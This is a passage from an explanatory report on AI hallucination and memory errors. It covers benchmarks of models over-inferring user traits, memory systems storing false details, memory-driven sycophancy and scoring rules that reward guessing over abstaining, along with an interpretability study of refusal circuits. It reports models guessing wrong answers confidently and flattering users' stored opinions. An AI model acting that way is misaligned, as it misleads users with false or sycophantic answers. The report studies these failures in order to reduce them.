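| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate but the highest rate by the judge's count. Sun, Zhang and Sheng suggest that models differ in how strictly they apply the labels. Qwen3-8B classed most of its guesses as reasonable, while Kimi K2.5 classed many as unsupported. A self-reported rate therefore depends on both how many guesses a model makes and how strictly it labels them. The two counts also cover different lists of claims. GPT-5.5 found almost three times as many claims in its own answers as the judge did.

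The study also reports that models whose self-reports show less over-inference tend to over-infer more. The rank correlation across the 12 models is −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the correlation shrinks to −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. The data support the weaker conclusion that self-reports are not useful for comparing models.

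Audits are more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Given one answer with a lot of over-inference and one with little, a model's own audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also stayed much closer to the evidence when asked only to list what they could infer from the three statements than when asked to write a convincing letter. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the listed inferences incorrect.

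### Errors in storing, updating and using memories

MirageBench starts from three correct statements, but a memory system in use has to extract facts from long conversations and update them when they change. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, tested these steps separately in memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. They generated conversations for 20 simulated users, marked 14,948 pieces of information in them, and wrote 3,467 questions about the users.

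| System | Facts stored, of those it should have stored | Accuracy of stored entries | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
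| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

Many errors begin when the system stores a memory. In one example, a user says a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike of the birds, and the system saves "dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant wrongly refers to the user's friends as Linda and Mark. The user replies about Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. The test included many such false details, which the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. MemOS stored 55% of them, while Memobase stored 19%, partly because it stored little overall.

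Updating looks safe at first, because no system made wrong updates more than 1.2% of the time. But that percentage includes all the updates the systems never attempted. A fairer measure is

wrong updates / (correct updates + wrong updates)

For Memobase, this is 0.55 / (5.20 + 0.55), or almost 10%. Missed updates can also do harm. If a user's health goes from good to poor and the system keeps the old entry, later advice will suit someone healthier. A system that never stored the original fact has nothing to update, which is why poor storage and missed updates tend to go together.

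Users see the errors made at the last stage. One user, Barbara, has just become a senior researcher, but when asked for her job title, the system calls her a lead research scientist. Even MemOS answered 15.2% of the questions incorrectly and left another 17.6% unanswered because it lacked the necessary memory.

In a longer version of the test, with unrelated chat mixed in, the share of facts that Mem0 stored fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. MemOS stored more facts than before, but the accuracy of its entries fell to 43.8%. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so MemOS's lead needs independent confirmation. The reported difficulty with updates is more credible because it affected MemOS too.

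### Correct memories in the wrong conversation

In January 2026, the sociologist Mark Carrigan asked GPT-5.2 about a book draft, and it kept talking about a different book. In *LLM enshittification mechanism #1*, Carrigan recalls being baffled until he realised that he had discussed the other book with it a month earlier. He showed the model his blog post about the mix-up and asked for an explanation, and the reply again brought in themes from the other book. ChatGPT had also saved plainly false notes about him, including that he has a son, but the other book was real, so in this case the assistant had used a true memory in the wrong context.

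Carrigan suspects that the word "book" was enough to make ChatGPT retrieve the old conversation. That is plausible, but he could not see what it had retrieved. ChatGPT gave the same explanation, but this is weak evidence because he had already told it what he thought had happened.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for this kind of failure, using 500 combinations of stored memories and a new question. In 200 of them, the memories came from another area of the user's life and should not have affected the answer. The median failure rate on these 200 was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

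That median makes the problem look more frequent than it is in ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations likely to cause failures. They also asked each question three times and counted it as failed if any of the three answers failed. If every answer had the same independent chance p of failing, then

1 − (1 − p)<sup>3</sup> = 0.53, so p ≈ 0.22

The true rate for single answers is probably higher than 22%, because some questions were harder than others, but below 53%. The memories cause most of the failures. When the researchers gave each question a random set of memories from elsewhere in the benchmark, the failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

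GPT-5.2 confused Carrigan's books even though it had the best score on this test. The test wouldn't have covered his case, because it involves memories from a different area of life, and two books by the same writer belong to the same area. It also puts short notes directly into the model's input, whereas ChatGPT had apparently drawn on a whole past conversation.

Another 200 combinations tested whether stored beliefs made the model too agreeable, or sycophantic. In an invented example, a note describes a user as an experienced investor who thinks diversification is for amateurs, and she later asks, neutrally, how to invest her savings. A sycophantic answer would recommend a few large bets because they suit her stored opinion. A combination again counted as failed if any of three attempts failed. The median failure rate was about 97%, and even GPT-5.2 failed on 59%.

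Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that gave the models only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At its strictest, it cut the average failure rate from 50% to 0% for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy. But it removed useful memories too, so the models failed on 97% of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20%. A similarity filter would also be a poor remedy for Carrigan's problem, since notes about one book are likely to resemble a question about another.

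### When a user's history changes a factual answer

A user's stored history can make a model answer a question wrongly even when the correct answer is the same for everyone. Suppose a user has often written about a favourite Portuguese novelist and then asks where a different novelist was born. The model would answer correctly without her history, but with it the model wrongly answers Portugal. This differs from over-inference because the model has made no claim about her, and everything in her stored history may be true.

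In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built PFQABench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions for 500 simulated users, to measure this. Half the questions require the user's history, and the other half are factual questions that the history should not affect. An error counts as personalisation-induced if the model answers correctly without the history and wrongly with it.

The proposed cause lies in the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Let h be the activations for a question alone and h′ those for the same question with the user's history. The history then shifts the activations by

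v = h′ − h

The researchers argue that v overlaps with the direction in which the model represents the fact, so adding personal information also moves the activations away from the right answer. They call this entanglement. If the two directions were at right angles, the history could affect the style of the answer without changing the fact.

As evidence, they compared activations with and without the history and found a larger shift when the personalised answer was wrong. This fits their theory but doesn't establish it. A wrong answer usually contains different words from the correct one, so its activations would differ whatever caused the mistake.

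Their remedy works inside the model while it answers. It first finds the layer where the history most changes the probability of the correct answer. A small classifier then estimates the risk that the history is distorting a fact. If the risk is high, the system subtracts v, which restores the activations the model would have had without the history. If the risk is low, it makes a smaller adjustment that can strengthen or weaken the history's influence.

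The researchers tested this on three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights and four ways of adding user history, 12 combinations in all. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from 8.8–40.4% to 58.0–85.2%, while accuracy on the personal questions fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 with retrieved history, factual accuracy rose from 8.8% to 80.4%.

The remedy works on this benchmark, but its success is not strong evidence for the theory. Subtracting v amounts to ignoring the history, so a simpler system that decided which questions need the history and left it out of the others might do nearly as well. Deciding when to intervene also appears to matter more than the exact adjustment. With Llama and retrieved history, replacing the classifier with random decisions cut the combined score from 57.6% to 31.0%, while replacing the adjustment with a random one cut it only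 to 52.4%. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so only the developer could add it to a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Labelling where each memory came from

Sun, Zhang and Sheng propose that a memory system label each stored trait as stated by the user, inferred by the model from linked evidence, or generated by the model without evidence. The assistant would treat anything without a link as a hypothesis. For Alex, "enjoys climbing" would link to his message, but "looking for a partner" would have no link, so the assistant would have to ask before relying on it. The study did not test this proposal.

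Many systems would first have to keep the necessary information, which they now discard. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Mem0 loses the record of where a memory came from when it updates the entry, and Memobase deletes the sources. Supermemory keeps the passage each memory came from. Keeping such records can also improve recall. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a system that separates evidence from claims. It outperforms existing systems on two long-conversation tests but needs more computation.

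A label also has to survive when the system shortens its notes. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the uncertainty either in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", or in a separate field marked "certainty". A model then compressed the notes severely, and a second reading checked whether the uncertainty remained. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of those with asides. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Labels therefore survive compression better than hedges in the text, but a system that compresses its notes this severely would still lose many of them. Software could instead store the label outside the text that the model rewrites.

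The harder problem is deciding who assigns the label. If the model that made the guess also labels it, the result depends on how strict that model is, and Qwen3-8B would label most of its guesses reasonable. A link to the user's exact words is better because someone else can check it. But *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the linked source can leave out real support from elsewhere in the history, and that well-supported facts can be combined into an unsupported memory. For example, a user might say in one message that she moved to Leeds in March and in another that she started a new job that month. A note that she moved for the job could link to both messages and still be wrong.

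The labels are worth adding because they would make over-inferences easier to find and remove. They would not have helped with Carrigan's books, since he really had discussed the other one, or in cases where an accurate history distorts a factual answer. They also need dates, because "Health is good" may be a direct quotation from a user whose health has since become poor.

### Real ChatGPT memories

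Simulated personas give researchers a known set of facts, but researchers can't use them to measure how often a product makes these errors. Few people ask an assistant to describe a home it has never heard about, and those who do are inviting a guess. Real users also reveal more than three facts, correct some mistakes and upload files. An assistant may also invent a sentence in a dating profile without the product ever saving it as a memory.

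*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved, taken from records donated by 80 users. A language model rated each entry against the user's messages and earlier memories.

| How far the user's history supports the memory | Share |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
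| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Only about 9% of the saved notes had weak support or none, compared with 41.6% of the claims in MirageBench. The two figures measure different things, since MirageBench tests answers that call for imagination. Some of the lowest-rated notes may also have been right, because the rating model could not see uploaded files. For example, ChatGPT saved a user's name while helping with a cover letter, and the name was probably in the file. The weakly supported notes are closer to over-inference. When a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which is quite likely, but the request could have been for a friend's party.

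Users explicitly asked ChatGPT to store only 4% of the memories. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, similarly found that ChatGPT saved more than 95% of the entries in a larger set of donated histories without being asked. They also found that it sometimes recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. Such a note could affect every later health answer, because the assistant may treat it as part of the patient's record.

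Both studies examined notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations. Since then, OpenAI has moved further towards memories that a background process writes from many chats. OpenAI evaluates whether the new system recalls useful facts, follows preferences and stays current, but these criteria don't directly cover how often it invents a trait. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes another feature, which lists the information behind a personalised answer. These controls would help someone like Carrigan find the wrong book, but only if he suspected that the error came from memory.

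Memory controls may not always work as expected. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that in tests from July 2025, assistants sometimes brought back memories that the user had deleted. It also describes a study of 38 real people in which memory made chatbots more likely to agree with users who were wrong. This supports PersistBench's finding on sycophancy, but 38 people are too few to establish how often it happens among hundreds of millions of users.

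## Why training rewards guessing: the argument of Kalai and colleagues and its test on current models

A model that reads three facts about a user's job and hobbies and then describes the user's home is guessing, when it could have said that it did not know. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers train and test them. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps with plausible text, and most tests then score a model higher for guessing than for admitting ignorance. OpenAI released the argument as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026.

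The preprint begins with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

The newest models differ widely in how often they guess wrong instead of admitting they don't know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now rarely gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Claude Fable 5.2 knows more but still guesses wrong on over half of the questions it doesn't get right.

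### From writing text to judging it

The first half of the argument concerns the base model, the model after pretraining and before post-training. A model trained on falsehoods would be expected to repeat them, so Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and show that a base model will still produce some.

Their proof connects writing with an easier task, which is looking at a finished text and judging whether it is valid. Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the whole body of writing from which the training text is a sample, and let p̂(x) be the probability that the model writes x. Any model can then take a quiz:

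1. Half of the quiz items come from p, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked from E at random, each equally likely.
2. For each item, the model's probability p̂(x) decides the answer. If it is above 1/|E|, the answer is "valid", and otherwise it is "error".
3. The share of wrong quiz answers is err<sub>iiv</sub>, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The share of the model's own writing that contains an error is err.

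The theorem sets a minimum for the second share:

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration at the quiz's cutoff. If T is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts from T and how often they occur in p.

The bound follows from the two ways to fail the quiz. One is to accept an error. Each error appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), and the model accepts only errors that it writes with probability above 1/|E|. It therefore writes these errors at least twice as often as it accepts them in the quiz.

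The other mistake is to reject a valid text, which happens when the text falls below the cutoff. Only half of the quiz comes from p, so these texts are twice as common in p as in the quiz. A model with a small δ writes texts from below the cutoff about as often as they occur in p. Few of these can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

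A single birthday shows how this works. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that writing about this person always gives the right date, but none of it is in the training sample. The model has learned that a date belongs in the sentence, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cutoff of 1/364. The model rejects every date in the quiz, including the right one, and gets half of the items wrong. No text is above the cutoff, so δ is 0, and

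err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 99.5%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text removes only some of the errors. If half of the writing about obscure birthdays is "I don't know", a calibrated model will give that answer half of the time and a random date the other half, so the bound falls only to about 49%.

### Facts that appear once

The same reasoning gives an error rate for a whole collection of facts, provided that they are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern links one answer to another. Knowing a thousand birthdays does not help anyone work out the next one. The rate depends on singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training text:

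sr = number of singletons / N

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose that 1,000 statements of birthdays include 200 about people whose birthday comes up only once, so sr is 20%. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 contain nothing about that person's birthday. By the same logic, the next statement from the same body of writing has about a 20% chance of concerning a birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate. The model will get nearly all of those birthdays wrong, so its error rate will be about 20%.

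The formal version includes some corrections and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million statements, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 18% when δ is 0. With 1,000 statements, the third term is larger than 1, so the bound is negative and doesn't constrain the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about sr, so for large collections the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

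The result fits the familiar pattern that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Every capital appears many times in the training data, whereas a private person's birthday may appear only in an obituary. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons and hallucination.

References to publications fit the singleton result less well. Academics list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few titles should be singletons. But GPT-4o made up most of its references when the OpenScholar team tested it without search. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles compared with a database. This may be right, but their theory then allows for hallucination whether a fact is rare or common, so high error rates on references are not evidence for the singleton result.

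### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Post-training removes many of the base model's errors, and the second half of the argument is about why some remain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever q is above zero, even for an unknown birthday, where q is 1/365.

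Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Even there, an unhelpful "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations would get a 5 or 6.

Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers look at scores when they choose data, training methods and which version to release, and a version that guesses more will score higher. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show it happening in any developer's decisions. Developers also choose the rewards they use in post-training, so public leaderboards aren't the only cause of guessing.

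Testing whether a model's stated confidence is accurate would not solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests, also measures calibration error, but a model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

### The break-even rule

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points, a guess earns on average

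q − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the penalty should therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 75%, for example, needs a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, but its own formula and the *Nature* version give 3.)

Assistant B, from the earlier calibration example, shows the effect. It got 76 of its 80 confident answers right and 14 of the 20 on which it was only 70% confident. It can answer all 100 questions or decline those 20.

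| Cost of an error | Confidence needed to answer | Score if B answers all 100 | Score if B declines 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 90 | 76 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 60 | 64 |
| 9 | Above 90% | 0 | 40 |

B should answer the doubtful questions when the penalty for an error is 1 point, because 70% is above the 50% threshold. When the penalty is 3 points, it should decline them.

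The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that penalising errors is not a new idea. Kalai and colleagues agree and cite work on it from 1970. Earlier versions of the American SAT exam also deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' own proposals are to state the penalty in each question and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests that few people look at.

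### Two models on SimpleQA

Tests on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two small OpenAI models, first without mentioning the scoring, then telling them to make their best guess because only correct answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
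| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.1 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

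When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and slightly overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, but its error rate rose by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. When it was free to decline, 43% of the answers it gave were right. GPT-5-mini was therefore mostly declining questions it would have got wrong, but declining would have lowered its rank on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

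If 1 point is deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini still scores −4.8 per 100 questions without the instruction, and o4-mini scores −56.2. Both scores are below the 0 that a model would get by never answering.

### Training and instructing models to abstain

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four larger models. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The net scores below deduct 1 point for each error.

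| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the penalty was stated, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped on its own, especially for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without further training.

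The models generally abstained more as the penalty stated in their instructions rose. But without the check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, because they answered many questions they were too unlikely to get right.

The paper also reports that the check helps when errors carry no penalty and the question includes an instruction to guess. That result is less impressive because the researchers changed the method for it. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining, so it effectively got a second attempt.

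Developers could use the same scoring as a reward in post-training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, training doesn't favour abstaining. If a wrong answer earns −3, abstaining is better whenever the model is less than 75% likely to be right. If each question stated its own penalty, a single model could in principle learn to guess in a pub quiz and decline when a mistake would be serious. The experiments changed only the prompts, so they don't show how well such training would work. A penalty too high for a weak model could also teach it to decline almost everything.

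Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for errors. Someone asking about a drug dose wants more caution than someone settling a bet, but both may phrase their question the same way. The assistant then has to estimate how serious an error would be.

### Calibration, and whether hallucination is inevitable

The bound for base models is weak unless δ is small. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the model wrote texts from above the cutoff too rarely or too often, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. OpenAI supports this with results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. These results cover a single older model choosing between four options, so they are only modest evidence about current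 models writing freely.

The bound therefore need not hold for the assistants people use, since post-training can make δ large. A large δ is not necessarily a fault. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure has a large δ because it says this far more often than the training text does, but it may still state its confidence accurately. The word "calibrated" can mean either that a model states its confidence accurately or that its δ is small, and a model can have one property without the other.

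In the extreme case of the birthday example, a model that only ever writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and its δ of 1 pushes the bound below zero. Several articles have called hallucination inevitable, and OpenAI replies that this applies only to base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and decline all others without ever hallucinating, but it would be useless for most purposes. This example shows that hallucination isn't strictly inevitable, but not how few errors a broadly useful assistant can make.

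### Search and questions without an answer

Search weakens the first half of the argument. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is a singleton in the training text, but an assistant that finds the obituary can copy the date. The second half still applies, because right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess when a search finds nothing convincing. In HalluHard, for example, even models with search made many unsupported claims.

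Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with search and larger models, because some answers will never be available, such as a birthday that nobody has published. This is often the case for questions about private people like Holmen. Many questions that users ask about themselves have the same problem. For example, no document records what stresses a MirageBench persona most.

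### Why the theory covers faulty conclusions less well

E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, so a false conclusion counts as an error and the general bound applies. The singleton result does not apply to conclusions, because they are not arbitrary facts. For example, a biologist could work out from the data why Kosmos's claim about mouse membranes was wrong.

Part of the theory concerns models that are poorly suited to a task. For example, an old type of language model chooses each word based only on the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it trains on. Newer models can have similar weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted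 the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

A modern model may be similarly poor at telling a sound scientific inference from a weak one. But the theory gives no way to calculate how poor, so it can't predict how often Kosmos's conclusions would fail.

"I don't know" is also rarely the right alternative to a faulty conclusion. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, for instance, the right alternative was a different explanation of the blank runs. OpenAI's preprint concedes that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple, because a model can also show uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. The incentive to guess could still carry over to research reports. If graders prefer a striking finding to "the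 data do not settle this", training on their ratings will favour striking findings. This is a reasonable extension of the argument, but the SimpleQA experiments don't test it.

### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Each needs a short, exact answer that only a specialist would be likely to know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tool and are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Another model grades the answers.

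The benchmark has two main measures besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that declined every question would have come fourth.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of questions it got wrong, about 12%. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Both published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

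Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports it as 4.2% and notes that this is the lowest among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Voss describes the rate as how often Carbon hallucinates on factual questions, but it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions Carbon didn't get right. Since Carbon got at least 45% right, it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly (4.2% × 55%).

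The table compares these two with some earlier models. Most of the error shares can be calculated from the published scores. The October 2026 update removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
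| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Updated | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Updated | At least 45% | At most 2.3% | At most 53% | At most 64 | 4% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model when Artificial Analysis listed it, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it gave far more wrong answers than Gemini did. The SimpleQA results showed the same pattern in much smaller models.

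The hallucination rate and the total number of errors can rank models differently, because

wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate is less than half of Fable 5.2's, but it gave almost twice as many wrong answers because it knew much less and so had many more chances to guess. The updated questions are harder, so the gap would probably be wider if both models had taken the same test. The rate shows what a model tends to do when it lacks the right answer, while the total shows how many false answers a user would receive. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the current list with 8%, and another tiny model at one point had the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%.

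Carbon's result is more impressive because the model also answers many questions correctly. Google's earlier models had some of the highest guessing rates. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for that model in late 2025, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* gave 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The fall to 4% within about a year is strong evidence that capable models don't have to guess often. The scores support the idea that models can be trained to abstain, but they don't show how Google achieved the fall or whether penalties in training caused it.

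Leaderboards have started to change as well. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main index, so guessing can now lower a model's score in a prominent ranking. The company's version of a legal benchmark is stricter and gives no credit to work with a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

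Fable 5.2's 12% counts against Mollick's suggestion that its weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, because the questions are simple factual ones and the model could decline to answer. The figure is not its error rate in everyday use, since the questions are unusually difficult and the model can't search.

Which of the two models is better depends on how much an error matters. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable's score falls to 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon's is at least 45 − 9 × 2.3, or about 24. Fable might decline more often if the question stated that penalty, as older models did on SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience gives every model the same general advice to abstain when unsure, so we can't tell from its scores how far Fable would adjust.

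## What happens inside the model: Anthropic's study of familiar and unfamiliar names

Scoring that rewards guesses helps explain why models guess, but not why the same model declines one question and invents an answer to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, decides whether to answer. In the questions Anthropic examined, the model declined by default, and a familiar name overrode that default. A name can be familiar even when the model hasn't learned the fact the user wants, and the model may then make one up.

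### Features and attribution graphs

A language model processes text through layers of artificial neurons. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked with features instead. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. To find them, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons from a dictionary of 30 million features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, report that about 235 of these are active on an average token. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

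An attribution graph maps how the active features influenced one another, and finally the next token, for one particular prompt. The total input to a feature t is

input to t = sum of (activity of s × weight from s to t)

over all the earlier features s that connect to it. A positive weight makes t more active and a negative one suppresses it. The feature switches on only if the total passes a threshold.

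For example, Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". But the graph describes the second network, which only approximates Haiku, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Haiku answered Sacramento.

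### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues first had Haiku complete a sentence saying that Michael Batkin, an unknown name, "plays the sport of". Haiku wrote "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The graph for the apology shows two competing groups of features. One group, related to sport, promoted the name of a sport. The other, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", promoted the apology and outweighed the first. Features that respond to the chat format activate the "can't answer" group, so the model declines any question by default. "Unfamiliar name" features activate the group further, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

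Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "basketball".

Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose the "can't answer" feature needs a total input above 2 to switch on:

| Name | Input from the chat format | Input from "unfamiliar name" | Input from "known" features | Total | Outcome |
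|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | +6 | +3 | 0 | 9 | Declines |
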